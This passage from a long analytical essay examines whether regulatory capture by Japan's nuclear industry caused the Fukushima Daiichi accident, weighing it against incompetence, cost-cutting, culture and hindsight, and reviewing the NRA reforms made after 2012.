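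The industry's moves into elected office are easier to trace. Kamikawa describes how TEPCO fell out with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party in 1993 over political donations. TEPCO's chairman, Gaishi Hiraiwa, also led Japan's main business federation and ended its role in arranging them. TEPCO later made peace by putting up a vice-president, Tokio Kano, as a party candidate in the 1998 upper house election. At the meeting where Kano announced his candidacy, the party's secretary-general said that half the marks for a good place on the party's list of candidates depended on the quality of a list of one million supporters.

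Kano won and became secretary-general of the party subcommittee that prepared the Basic Act on Energy Policy. The act, passed in June 2002, put stable supply and the environment ahead of market competition. It did not mention promoting nuclear power, out of consideration for the party's coalition partner, but Kamikawa thinks its support for nuclear power was clear enough. Kano's influence was on energy policy, which is only distantly related to safety decisions such as the height of a sea wall.

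The utilities were also well represented in local politics. Kamikawa counts 99 serving employees of nine utilities, 23 of them from TEPCO, who sat in local assemblies with the support of their unions. Ninety-one still drew a company salary. Many ran study meetings on nuclear power in their districts or voted against resolutions to abandon it. Councillors paid by a utility are in a poor position to question its plant, even though voters chose them and they may sincerely believe in the company's business.

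### Why the regulator knew less than the companies

Japanese ministries usually move their career officials to a new post every two or three years, which produces generalists and is supposed to stop officials from growing too close to any one group of companies. At NISA, this rotation worked against the regulator. An official who had begun to understand reactors might soon leave for trade or industrial policy, and the replacement might come from a part of METI that promoted nuclear power. The utilities' engineers could stay in the same field for thirty years. After a few rotations, they might well remember the reasons for an old NISA ruling better than anyone at the agency.

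The Diet commission listed three reasons why the regulators did not stand up to the industry: they had less expertise than the operators, they feared lawsuits over plants they had already approved, and NISA was part of METI. In its conclusions on the regulators, it named lack of expertise as a cause of their capture. An agency that cannot check a company's calculation has to accept it, ask the company for another or delay the decision, all of which suit the owner of an existing plant. In an extreme example, the NSC had the operators write its reasons for ignoring long blackouts. The NSC had expert members, however, so rotation alone cannot explain that decision.

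The preface to the commission's Japanese report also blames the wider career system. Ministries and companies hired graduates straight from university, promoted them by seniority and employed them for life. The preface calls these people "single-track" elites, for whom following precedent and protecting the organisation became important duties. In such a system, an official who calls an old safety ruling wrong is also criticising seniors, who may still influence promotions.

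Kurokawa accepted that the regulators lacked expertise. But at the commission's fifth meeting, where a former head of the US nuclear regulator testified, he said that regulators could not use as an excuse that operators knew more or had the primary responsibility for safety. A paper published by the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房) reproduces his comment. The two positions are compatible, because an agency may lack the expertise to judge a plant and still be at fault for failing to ask for better staff, or for approving what it could not judge.

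The nuclear engineers Morimoto and Sawada argued in *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* that improving the expertise of the regulator's senior managers was urgent, but reorganising the agency was not. One worked for the company NuFact Associates and the other at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, and their paper appeared in an Atomic Energy Society collection. Requiring more nuclear expertise would also mean giving more posts to people like them. Still, the commission agreed with them that a new name and a new place in the government would not be enough.

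Masaya Yasui (安井正也), an official who helped build the NRA's secretariat, later wrote that its founders wanted a staff unlike both the earlier nuclear regulators and the policy ministries, but they had to start with the people available. *Power Politics* (Kingston, 2012) reports that 460 of the new body's 480 staff came from NISA and the NSC.

Recruiting specialists may fill a regulator with the industry's former classmates and colleagues, because most people who understand reactors well have trained in the same few departments or worked for the companies that build and run them. But rotating officials between posts leaves the regulator without enough expertise. The Diet commission tried to avoid both problems by recommending international exchanges, foreign advisers and a ban on officials returning to ministries that promote nuclear power.

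The state had some technical expertise of its own. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), which supported NISA, did the analysis behind the Diet commission's argument that Unit 1 might have had a small, undetected leak. JNES's specialists could produce results that were awkward for an operator, at least after the accident had made such results more acceptable.

### Where the graduates went

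In the 1960s the government encouraged universities to open nuclear engineering departments because the new industry needed engineers and officials. Kamikawa writes that graduates of the University of Tokyo's department went to ministries, research institutes, reactor makers and utilities. They included Sakae Muto, the TEPCO executive who in 2008 sent the tsunami question to the civil engineers' society. Three of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission on the day of the accident, including its chairman, Shunsuke Kondo, were also graduates. People from the industry moved back to the university as specially appointed professors.

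One would expect this in any small technical field, and it does not show that Kondo favoured Muto. But it means a regulator, a policymaker and a utility executive could have had the same teachers, and cultural capture depends on that kind of connection.

A critical professor could also lose students. Professors in Japan often help their students find work, and most employers in nuclear engineering belonged to the nuclear village. Students who feared that a critic's recommendation would count against them could choose another laboratory. No company would have to threaten anyone, so the pressure would leave almost no evidence. That also makes it easy to assume, without proof, that the pressure was strong.

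Students lost interest in nuclear engineering after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and in 1993 the University of Tokyo renamed its department "quantum systems engineering". By 2004, according to Kamikawa, no Japanese university had a department named after nuclear engineering. METI and the education ministry then set up a joint scheme to subsidise training, and two private universities opened new departments in 2008 and 2010. Professors in a shrinking field had good reason to want the industry to grow, whatever they thought of its safety record.

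### Critics at Tokyo, Kyoto and the state institute

The most detailed account of exclusion, retold by Kamikawa, comes from Ikuro Anzai, a radiation protection specialist who trained in the University of Tokyo's nuclear engineering department and criticised nuclear policy. Anzai had to leave the department and became a research assistant in the medical faculty, where colleagues were told not to speak to him. Another assistant turned away researchers who came from other universities to work with him. A TEPCO employee sat at the next desk and reported on his activities to the company. People followed him to lectures and recorded them. Eventually someone from TEPCO offered to pay for him to spend three years in the United States.

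Much of this rests on Ikuro Anzai's own testimony, and memories of a long grievance can become fixed over the years. But there were witnesses when a professor said, in a speech at the department's fifteenth-anniversary party in 1975, that its only blemish was having produced Anzai. The remark does not confirm the surveillance, but it suggests that at least one senior figure felt safe insulting a critic in front of the whole profession.

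Kamikawa describes more systematic control at the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, a state body. From 1965, towns where utilities planned to build plants began asking its researchers to lecture on light-water reactors, the type Japan was adopting. Someone checked what the speakers said, and the ruling party or a power company sometimes complained. By about 1970, researchers could not publish papers, speak at conferences or comment in the press unless they said these reactors were safe and economical. If this account is right, these controls matter more than one man's treatment, because they would have distorted the published evidence that officials and other scientists relied on.

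From the 1970s, six critics of nuclear power at Kyoto University's Research Reactor Institute helped residents bring lawsuits against nuclear plants. Supporters called them the "Kumatori Six" after the town where the institute stands. The best known, Hiroaki Koide, joined the institute in 1974 and retired in 2015 as an assistant professor, a junior rank for someone with four decades of service.

People often cite Koide's career as proof that the village punished dissent. His low rank fits that explanation, but promotion also depends on publications, vacancies and whether a person wants to run a laboratory. A fair test would compare the six with colleagues who joined at about the same time and had similar research records. The institute kept employing Koide while he campaigned against the technology it was set up to study. A secure job at a low rank is a milder penalty than Anzai's, and it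 left the critics free to testify in court.

Two further cases depend less on a critic's own memory. In 2000 a whistleblower told the ministry that TEPCO had been falsifying repair and maintenance records at its nuclear plants since the 1980s. The ministry told TEPCO's executives that they had a whistleblower, and ordered the company's reactors to shut for inspection only after the press reported the falsification. Others in the industry could see that if they contacted the regulator, it might alert the company they were reporting.

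The other case concerns residents who had refused the state benefits offered for accepting a nuclear plant. In 2002 the Center for Development of Power Supply Regions gave a municipal office a list of their names that a utility had drawn up, according to Japan Press Weekly (2011). Shiokawa, the Communist legislator, also found that retired METI officials had filled the centre's directorships since it opened in 1990. The case shows that a utility, a body run by former officials and a local government shared the names of people who had refused the benefits, though it does not prove that anybody punished them.

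### Katsuhiko Ishibashi and the 2006 guideline

Ishibashi, the seismologist who had challenged the magnitude 6.5 assumption in 1997, was not a typical excluded critic. He was a professor at Kobe University and did not depend on nuclear engineers for his career. In 1997 he warned of what he called *genpatsu shinsai*, a combined earthquake and nuclear disaster in which the damage from each would make the other harder to manage. The NSC still gave him a seat on the panel that revised its seismic guideline.

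He resigned in August 2006, in the last stage of the work. He said he was protesting a position he considered unscientific, and he thought the new guideline would still let utilities underestimate the shaking a plant might face. The NSC adopted the guideline the following month.

In the panel's defense, the revised guideline was stricter than the old one and led TEPCO to more than double the shaking it assumed at Fukushima Daiichi. The committee also had to finish at some point, and Ishibashi lost the argument without being silenced. Unlike Anzai, he had a seat and used it. But membership alone gives even a panel's best-known critic little power if the panel can hear the objections and publish much the same text.

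Events soon supported part of the objection. In 2005 a court had found no scientific evidence for residents' claim that an active fault ran close to TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. In July 2007 a magnitude 6.8 earthquake shook the plant harder than its design allowed for. TEPCO later admitted that it had identified the fault in 2003, apparently without telling the authorities. A stricter guideline or a more open panel could not have worked properly while the company kept such a finding to itself.

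Ishibashi was later one of the ten members of the Diet commission, whose report has a section on how the 2006 guideline came about. Because he had left that process in protest, the section is not independent support for his complaint.

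## Was capture the cause? Comparisons and rival explanations

Donations, retirement jobs and lobbying plans show that the utilities had the motive and the means to influence their regulators. They do not show that the utilities succeeded, let alone that their influence led to the accident. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) compares this kind of evidence to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. Detectives would want to question the son, but the argument alone would not be enough to convict him.

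### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- set out what the public interest required, in a form that critics could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

They accept that the test will miss some real cases, because proof of intent is hard to find, but they think false diagnoses are much more common. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the new federal railroad commission, because it would come to see things as the railroads did. The letter contains only one interested person's prediction, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture. FEPC's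 files on the radiation scientists have a similar weakness.

The standard also covers rules that a regulator never writes. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms make regulation weaker than lawmakers intended or than would serve the public interest. This is the relevant kind for Japan, where the utilities wanted fewer requirements. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system.

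Few people have tested regulators this way. According to an article in ProMarket, this is because there is a lack of agreed measures and qualified auditors who could apply them without bias. The Diet commission, whose members included Ishibashi, also lacked such auditors.

### Applying the standard to Fukushima

The easiest model of the public interest to defend is the one international bodies had already written down. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs 2012), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expected plant owners to study prehistoric as well as recorded events, so that they could protect plants against ones that might occur only once in 10,000 years. By the 2000s, Japanese researchers had found sediment layers suggesting that massive tsunamis flooded the region about once every 1,000 years. At that rate, a plant has roughly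 a 4% chance of being hit during forty years of operation, compared with 0.4% for a once-in-10,000-years event.

Public demand may also explain Japan's nuclear policy, since the public wanted cheap electricity and less imported oil, and kept electing governments that promoted nuclear power. Carpenter and Moss note that some people regard repeated majority choices as the most legitimate measure of the public interest. But it is hard to read those votes as consent to the risk, because voters had heard for decades that a serious accident could not happen. *What is the Background of Fukushima Daiichi Accident?* (Kitamura 2013), a commentary by a member of the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, adds that nuclear power never became an issue in a national election.

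Policy departed from this model mostly through inaction. The NSC's basic design guide, last updated in 1990, did not mention tsunamis by name, although the IAEA had called for computer modelling of them in 1983. In 2002 TEPCO raised its assumed tsunami height above the level of the seawater pumps, but NISA did not update the plant's licence. A senior official told Acton and Hibbs that the agency had neither commissioned nor reviewed any study of how far a tsunami would run up the site. In February 2011 NISA approved ten more years of operation for Unit 1 after a review that did not reconsider tsunamis. Other countries' reviews of old reactors also concentrated on ageing equipment, which weakens that approval as evidence.

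FEPC's negotiating plans are good evidence of the industry's intent. The Diet commission's Japanese digest says the industry's pressure was powerful because of TEPCO's close relationship with METI. Whether the industry's actions caused a decision, and whether that decision mattered on 11 March, varies by case.

| Decision | The industry's part | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|
| NSC rules out long blackouts (1993) | Operators wrote the official reasons | Doubtful |
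| Severe-accident measures stay voluntary | FEPC lobbied in 2010; less evidence for 1992 | Binding rules would probably have reduced the harm |
| NISA orders no tsunami protection after 2006 | TEPCO delayed and withheld its 15.7-metre result; little direct evidence of lobbying | Probably large |
| NISA keeps the American B.5.b order to itself | None known | Possibly large |

The evidence of capture is strongest for the blackout decision, but that decision's link to the meltdowns is doubtful. From 1988, American plants had to withstand a blackout of four to eight hours, depending on the site, whereas the blackout at Fukushima lasted for days. Some senior European experts told Acton and Hibbs that the Fukushima units probably already met the American rule. Morimoto and Sawada put much of the blame on the regulator, but they thought that a formal requirement for longer blackouts might not have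 prevented the accident, though it would have made the operators' response surer.

The tsunami decisions mattered most, but the files contain little sign that anyone asked NISA to be lenient about them. To connect capture with the accident, one has to make the reasonable but unproven inference that a regulatory system that was used to accepting the operators' reasoning on blackouts treated tsunamis the same way.

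NISA inspected plants and in 2006 pressed the utilities on tsunamis, so Japan was probably safer with it than with no regulator. By that comparison the capture was weak, though "weak" seems the wrong word for capture that may have contributed to three meltdowns. The Diet commission called for a fundamentally different regulator, which is more consistent with strong capture.

### Four plants and one tsunami

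The tsunami of 11 March also struck three other nuclear plants on the same coast, all under NISA. None of them melted down.

| Plant | Owner | Ground at main buildings | Tsunami height | Outside power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | TEPCO | 10 m | about 13 m | lost |
| Fukushima Daini | TEPCO | 12 m | about 9 m | one line survived |
| Onagawa | Tohoku Electric | 14.8 m | about 13 m | one line survived |
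| Tokai Daini | Japan Atomic Power | 8 m | about 5.4 m | lost |

The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi and met a wave of about the same height. The earthquake lowered the coast there by about a metre, which left the plant's ground only about 80 centimetres above the wave. Tohoku Electric had chosen the ground level around 1970, on the advice of a committee of its own engineers and outside specialists. Accounts usually credit Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company, who insisted on high ground because of the Jogan tsunami of 869. At about the same time, TEPCO was cutting a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres for Fukushima Daiichi. Kitamura writes that TEPCO's management wanted a low site to save electricity on pumping seawater.

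However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the companies' attitudes. Onagawa is on the Sanriku coast, where tsunamis killed thousands of people in 1896 and 1933, so anyone building there had an obvious reason for caution. Fukushima had no such record. The decision also came three decades before NISA opened, and the government at the time licensed both sites.

Tokai Daini, about 160 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, is a better test because its protection was recent. After Ibaraki prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007, Japan Atomic Power raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The old wall would have been about half a metre too low for the 2011 tsunami. The company had not finished sealing the holes where pipes entered the two pump pits. Water got into the unsealed pit and disabled a pump that cooled one emergency generator,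 but the sealed pit stayed dry, so the pumps for the other two kept working. The plant had already lost outside power, and Acton and Hibbs conclude that without this work it would almost certainly have lost all three generators as well.

The company built the wall in response to a prefecture, not on NISA's orders. The company was also part of the nuclear village, since the big utilities owned it and TEPCO was its largest shareholder. A member of the village could evidently take a tsunami warning seriously and act on it within about three years, at modest cost.

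Both plants had the same regulator, so regulatory capture cannot explain why one melted down and the other did not, but it can explain why the regulator left each owner to decide how well to protect its plant. A strict regulator would have set a minimum standard for every plant. It would also have noticed that one company was sealing its pump rooms against a hazard while a larger company was still asking a learned society to study it.

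Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres down the coast, makes it harder to blame the accident on TEPCO's character. It had the same owner and a similar approach to safety, but the wave there was about 4 metres lower, so some of the difference in outcome between the two plants was luck.

### Plants in other countries

Lipscy, Kushida and Incerti (2013), in *The Fukushima disaster and Japan's nuclear plant vulnerability in comparative perspective*, compared 89 coastal nuclear plants worldwide. They first studied the Japanese plants hit by the tsunami and identified three factors that mattered early in the crisis: the plant's elevation, the height of its sea wall, and the position and waterproofing of its backup generators. They then collected the same data for all 89 plants and compared it with historical wave heights nearby.

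Japanese plants had little protection by international standards, but protection varied a good deal from plant to plant, both in Japan and elsewhere. Older plants and those of the largest utilities (in Japan, TEPCO, Kansai Electric and Chubu Electric) were particularly exposed. Fukushima Daiichi was not the most vulnerable plant in Japan. The United States had the second-largest number of poorly protected plants, after Japan.

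Japan may look worse in the ranking of countries partly because its tsunami records go back further. Records for East Asia cover about 2,000 years and those for the United States only about 350, so a rare, enormous wave is more likely to appear in the Japanese record.

The finding about company size is more relevant to capture, because the Japanese utilities all had the same regulator. The large companies' plants were less well protected, as we would expect if those companies could resist demands that small ones had to accept. But large utilities may also have built their plants earlier, when engineers knew less. Comparing plants of the same age would help separate the effect of influence from that of age. The study also has no measure of capture, so it cannot show that countries with more independent regulators had safer plants.

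Acton and Hibbs compared regulators' decisions more directly. In December 1999 a storm surge flooded part of the Blayais plant in France. The French authorities treated this as a failure of the whole method for assessing floods and ordered all 19 French nuclear stations to reconsider their defences. Every station had to waterproof its vulnerable rooms, and some had to raise their dikes. The work took seven years and cost 110 million euros, or less than 6 million per station. Japanese officials knew about the flood but did not rigorously re-examine Japan's plants.

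Taiwan had protected its Chinshan plant, which had nearly the same design as Units 2 and 3 at Fukushima. The plant stood 12 metres above the sea, with gas-turbine generators at 22 metres and reservoirs of cooling water at 62 metres. The 2011 wave would have flooded the ground at Chinshan but not reached the generators or the reservoirs.

Acton and Hibbs argue from such cases that the Fukushima accident was preventable. They are confident that better engineering would have saved the plant, but less sure that anyone would have seen the need for it. They write that good practice "might" have led TEPCO to predict the tsunami, and chose "might" over "would" because warnings are easier to recognise afterwards. Writing before the criminal trial, they wrongly thought that TEPCO's 2008 calculation assumed a repeat of the Jogan earthquake, but their argument does not depend on this.

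Other countries also had gaps in nuclear safety. German rules did not require a backup way to remove a reactor's heat if the main water supply failed, and in France only a reactor still under construction had one. Belgium reviewed its flood defences in 2006 and 2007 but had not made all the recommended changes by March 2011. Japan was behind on tsunami protection and backup power, but it was not uniquely careless. Some of its failures may reflect how slowly any regulator responds to an event that has not yet happened in its own country.

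### "Made in Japan"

In his English foreword to the report of NAIIC, the Diet commission, Kurokawa wrote that the disaster's fundamental causes lay in Japanese culture. He added that the result "may well have been the same" if other Japanese people had held the same posts. The foreword does not mention regulatory capture.

The foreword in the commission's Japanese digest begins instead with politicians, officials and business leaders uniting behind a national goal during the years of rapid growth. It says capture grew out of that alliance, and cites almost fifty years of one-party rule by the Liberal Democrats, along with seniority and lifetime employment in ministries and companies. It also mentions culture, as a mindset that took these arrangements for granted. But foreign readers were told mainly about national character, rather than about these institutions, which voters and legislators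 could change.

The conclusions in both languages are closer to the Japanese foreword, since they locate the root causes in organisations and regulatory systems. Kurokawa has continued to combine the two explanations. Kurokawa and Ninomiya call capture the main finding, then argue that the mindset many Japanese people share must change so that they see dissent as an obligation.

Soon after the report came out, the political scientist Gerald Curtis objected in the *Financial Times* that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility. This objection is as much moral as factual, since an explanation can be true even if it is convenient for the guilty. But the facts also count against the cultural explanation. Japanese engineers raised the wall at Tokai Daini, and a Japanese committee chose high ground for Onagawa. After the accident in March, Japanese utility managers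 also changed their plans faster than national character could have changed. Within weeks they announced sea walls, higher generators and waterproof pump rooms, and Chubu Electric began preparing the ground for an 18-metre wall in April.

Some insiders nevertheless find the cultural account convincing. People with long experience of the nuclear programme told Acton and Hibbs that its regulatory failures came from a lack of accountability and from a society that disliked challenges to authority. Kitamura calls "made in Japan" an apt description and gives the example of helmets. Visitors to one French nuclear factory did not have to wear them, but everyone at Japanese sites did, even in offices, because people preferred a simple rule that inconvenienced everybody equally. The example may illustrate how Japanese companies confused visible precautions with safety, but it does not explain why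 they left generators in basements.

A narrower argument is easier to defend, that the norms of a ministry or a utility can discourage dissent whatever the wider nation is like. But Carpenter and Moss would not count a shared outlook as capture unless companies had deliberately promoted it for their own benefit. The utilities' advertising meets that condition, while the seniority system does not, because it was the normal way to run any large Japanese organisation.

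### Incompetence

A regulator may fail because it is bad at its job. Morimoto and Sawada listed three root causes of the accident, none involving bribery or pressure: NISA was slow to decide on new safety issues, had no system for reviewing old rules, and had no formal process for handling experts who disagreed. They pointed out that the American regulator reviewed its guidelines about every five years and had a procedure for staff to challenge its technical positions in writing.

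NISA's leadership also changed too often for anyone to complete a difficult reform. Five directors-general served between January 2001 and August 2011, about two years each. The heads of the Swedish regulator stayed seven years on average, while French commissioners had six-year terms and American commissioners had five-year terms. In the United States, the last four heads of the reactor regulation office before 2005 had each worked in nuclear safety for more than 20 years.

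Sweden's regulator also showed how a competent regulator handles its own mistakes. In 1992 a valve at the Barsebäck plant opened by accident, and the escaping steam tore off insulation that partly blocked the inlet to an emergency cooling pump. No country had considered this in its safety reviews. The regulator's director asked the government to have international experts examine the agency. The IAEA reviewed Japan's regulator, NISA, in 2007, but the review was limited in scope, and the Japanese government had not requested the follow-up by the time of the Fukushima accident.

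Incompetence explains some things better than capture does. Frequent staff changes and a poor system for handling foreign information would be enough to explain NISA's failure to pass on the B.5.b order.

NISA's mistakes on accident risks mostly allowed existing reactors to keep running, but this is limited evidence of capture. A captured regulator might be expected to err mainly in the industry's favour, and an incompetent one to demand some useless measures as well as miss some necessary ones. However, a regulator that was merely slow would have much the same record as a captured one, because reactors also keep running when the regulator does nothing.

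What officials knew is a better guide. NISA's 2006 warning to the utilities shows that it understood the tsunami risk. Haruki Madarame, the NSC's chairman, testified to the Diet commission that as global safety standards improved, "we wasted our time coming up with excuses" for not meeting them. Kingston uses the remark in *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis* to illustrate institutional complacency. It is also evidence that officials were not simply ignorant, because people who make excuses for not meeting a standard know that they aren't meeting it. Madarame had an interest in sharing the blame by then, but the admission also reflected badly on him.

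### Cost-cutting

TEPCO's wish to save money is more a part of the capture explanation than a rival to it, because it gave the company a reason to want lenient rules. The Diet commission found that TEPCO's managers treated a shutdown or a lost lawsuit as the business risk, rather than the harm an accident would do to people nearby. Kitamura describes an industry that kept trying to run its reactors more of the time, especially after scandals had forced shutdowns.

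The profit motive alone, though, does not explain why TEPCO failed to spend the money on protection, because Tohoku Electric and Japan Atomic Power also had budgets and did spend on it. It also does not explain the state's behaviour. Companies in every dangerous industry have reasons to economise on safety, which is why regulators exist. A regulator that could not make TEPCO spend the money had failed, whatever TEPCO's motives were.

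### Uncertainty and hindsight

Nobody had predicted the earthquake itself. In January 2011 the government's earthquake research body repeated its forecast of a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi within thirty years. The earthquake that struck had a magnitude of 9.0 and released nearly 180 times as much energy as the forecast one would have. Similar surprises have happened in other countries. Acton and Hibbs list a tsunami that flooded pumps at an Indian plant in 2004 and an earthquake that exceeded the design limit of an American plant in August 2011. In both cases the operators shut the reactors down safely.

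But a plant owner did not need to predict a magnitude 9.0 earthquake to see the danger. Two weeks after the accident, Onishi and Glanz (2011) reported in the *New York Times* that seismologists and tsunami experts thought an earthquake as small as magnitude 7.5 could have sent water over the bluff at Fukushima. One historical list contains twelve tsunamis in and around Japan since 1498 that reached more than 10 metres, or about one every 43 years. Both facts are less damning than they seem, because an earthquake of that size would have had to happen in the wrong place and the list covers the whole country.

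Uncertainty is a good reason to doubt any single estimate of the wave height, so it is a fair defence of an executive who hesitated over a very high wall, but not of one who left a pump room unsealed. Watertight doors and a generator on higher ground help against a wide range of waves, and an owner can install them before seismologists agree. Japan Atomic Power faced the same uncertain science as TEPCO.

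Hindsight affects which cases people study as well as how they read warnings. People study Fukushima Daiichi because it failed. Other exposed plants in Japan had the same regulator but happened not to be in the tsunami's path. If it had struck one of them, investigators would have found a different set of ignored memos. The best protection against this bias is evidence from before the accident, such as Iida's 1999 objection to putting the regulator inside METI, and comparisons that include plants that survived.

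### Accounts by engineers

*STAMP Applied to Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Disaster* (Uesako 2016), an MIT master's thesis by an employee of Japan's environment ministry, criticizes the Diet commission for concentrating on blaming TEPCO and the regulator. The thesis uses a systems engineering method that treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst lists everyone with some control over safety and what each was supposed to prevent, identifies the actions or omissions that let the danger through, and then asks why each action or omission seemed reasonable at the time.

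The analysis covers TEPCO, NISA, the NSC and the prime minister's office, as well as the education ministry, the prefecture, the host towns and General Electric, which designed the reactors. Uesako concludes that all of them fell short and communicated badly with one another. The safety myth, reinforced by weak leadership, bureaucracy and a lack of resources at the regulators, limited what each did to prepare for a severe accident.

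This usefully corrects accounts that blame only two parties, and it explains the confused evacuation better than capture does. But analysts who look for a contribution from every participant will usually find one, so the conclusion that everyone contributed follows partly from the method. The method also doesn't rank the contributions. It classes a town's unrealistic evacuation drills and a company's delay in protecting its generators as failures of control, though only the company could have kept the reactors cool. It also doesn't test whether the industry meant to weaken regulation, which Carpenter and Moss require to call something capture.

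Two commentaries in the journal of the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, neither representing the society as a whole, show that people in the profession understood the accident differently. In 2011, Morimoto and Sawada saw mainly a badly managed regulator. Two years later, Kitamura described a system of vested interests among politicians, officials, utilities, reactor makers, host towns, and universities that depended on the industry for research money and their students' jobs. Kitamura's account is close to the critics' picture of the nuclear village, and it carries extra weight because it comes from someone inside the industry.

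Kitamura traces the trouble to the 1960s, when Japanese utilities bought complete American plants before the country had the expertise to assess them. The physicist Hideki Yukawa resigned from the Atomic Energy Commission in protest at the haste. Later the utilities handed much of their maintenance to contractors and came to depend on the manufacturers for knowledge, while the regulators depended on the utilities. On this account, TEPCO, like the regulators, was sometimes short of expertise, which does not fit well with the picture of an expert company manipulating an ignorant agency.

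Kitamura also argues that opponents of nuclear power played a part, because their lawsuits pushed the government and utilities to insist that old plants were safe enough. But the plaintiffs were asking courts to examine the risks, and the government and utilities chose to respond by claiming complete safety.

### Where capture adds something

Three facts are hard to explain without capture. Operators wrote the NSC's reasons for a decision that favoured them, which neither scientific uncertainty nor national culture would require. NISA knew that TEPCO had fallen behind on the backcheck but did not disclose the delay, although doing so would have taken no technical expertise. And FEPC's negotiating plans aimed to protect existing reactors from backfits and lawsuits, both of which the regulators then avoided. Incompetence might explain any one of these facts, but together they suggest that the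 regulators had come to treat the industry's problems as their own.

Capture also does not explain NISA's silence about B.5.b, the doubts about the 2002 earthquake evaluation among disaster officials who had no nuclear plants to protect, or the different choices utilities made under the same regulator. It fits poorly with TEPCO's decision to withhold the 15.7-metre result from NISA for three years.

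Even a fully independent regulator might not have prevented the meltdowns. It would have had to take the disputed evaluation seriously, order protection early enough, and insist on watertight rooms as well as a wall. If each step had an illustrative 70% chance, the chance of all three would have been about a third. Capture better explains why so many of Japan's reactors had weak protection against rare events than why this plant failed. The plant's failure depended on where TEPCO had excavated its site and where the wave was highest.

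## What changed after 2012, and what that shows

If the old structure made the regulators lenient, a new structure should have changed how they behaved. Japan's reforms came close to testing this. In September 2012 Japan abolished NISA and the NSC and moved regulation out of METI. By July 2013 the new regulator, the NRA, could order backfits. Nearly all of the NRA's first staff came from the two old bodies, so new personnel can't explain any early change in behavior.

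### The seven recommendations

The Diet commission ended its report with seven recommendations. The law requires the cabinet to tell the Diet each year what it has done about them. The cabinet's fiscal 2020 report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会の報告書を受けて講じた措置* ("Measures taken in response to the commission's report"), separates the government's tasks from those the commission gave to the Diet.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | What happened |
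|---|---|---|
| 1. A permanent Diet committee to oversee the regulator, with independent expert advisers | Diet | The lower house set up a committee in 2013 and an advisory board in 2017 |
| 2. Clear roles for the state, local authorities and operators in a crisis | Government | New emergency bodies and guidelines; eight of 13 plant areas had agreed response plans by March 2021 |
| 3. Long-term protection of residents' health and livelihoods | Government | Decontamination outside the most restricted zones finished in March 2018; compensation reached 10 trillion yen by March 2021 |
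| 4. Monitoring of utilities, including Diet-led audits with a right to enter their sites | Both | The NRA publishes its contacts with utilities, and the industry reviews its own plants; the Diet created no audit body |
| 5. An independent, open and expert regulator | Government | The NRA opened in September 2012 |
| 6. New nuclear laws, including backfit | Government | Parliament amended the law in 2012; new standards followed in 2013 and new inspections in 2020 |
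| 7. Independent commissions on questions the inquiry left open | Diet | The Diet created none |

The ministries did more than parliament. Kurokawa and Ninomiya complained in 2018 that the lower house had called the commission's members to only one hearing and the upper house had done nothing substantial. They considered the seven-member advisory board, which Kurokawa chaired, a welcome but late start.

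The lower house committee, which now also covers reconstruction after the earthquake, was still questioning the NRA in late 2026. On 3 December, according to *Akahata*, the NRA's secretariat apologised to the committee for using artificial intelligence to alter documents it had given the Communist legislator Kotaro Tatsumi. The committee therefore does some of what the commission wanted, but it depends on the NRA for its documents and has no inspectors of its own.

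The NRA has continued the technical investigation in place of the independent commissions. It made 11 site surveys at Fukushima Daiichi in fiscal 2020, found heavy contamination under the concrete lids above the Unit 2 and 3 reactors, and concluded that the Unit 3 explosion happened in several stages. A regulator can do this kind of work well, but it is poorly placed to investigate how regulators behave, which was the Diet commission's main subject.

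### The NRA's design

Five commissioners run the NRA. The prime minister appoints them with the consent of both houses, and ministers cannot direct their decisions. The NRA is part of the environment ministry, where Iida had wanted the regulator in 1999. In 2015 a government team considered moving it to the Cabinet Office to make it more independent, but saw no need to.

The commissioners hold their decision-making meetings in public, and the secretariat publishes records of its meetings with utilities. Shunichi Tanaka, the first chairman, thought operators "couldn't say anything peculiar" in front of an audience. This openness was aimed at the kind of private lobbying FEPC had done.

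The amended law requires reactors of any age to meet the current standards. The July 2013 standards also made severe-accident measures compulsory, and the NRA can forbid an owner to run a reactor that doesn't meet them.

The rule on careers, known as the no-return rule, bars NRA secretariat staff from transferring to government offices that promote nuclear power. It is in the supplementary provisions of the law that created the NRA. The government's 2012 bill applied the rule only to senior officials. According to a July 2026 editorial in *Akahata*, the Communists and the Liberal Democrats, both then in opposition, insisted that it cover all secretariat staff, and the government agreed.

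For the first five years, the rule let officials go back if their aptitude or wishes gave an unavoidable reason. The law also bars moves only to organisations responsible for promoting nuclear power, so officials can still join a part of METI that has nothing to do with reactors. And it does not stop METI officials from joining the regulator. In July 2022, people who had begun their careers at METI held all three of the secretariat's top posts.

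Advisers must disclose their industry funding, but research money does not disqualify them from reviewing a plant.

The reform also addressed the shortage of expertise. In March 2014, the NRA absorbed JNES, the technical body that had supported NISA, and opened a training centre. By January 2021 the NRA had 1,013 staff, about twice as many as when it was established. In fiscal 2020 it hired 21 people with work experience in companies and elsewhere, so it still gets some of its knowledge from outside, which is probably unavoidable.

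### Refusals and long reviews

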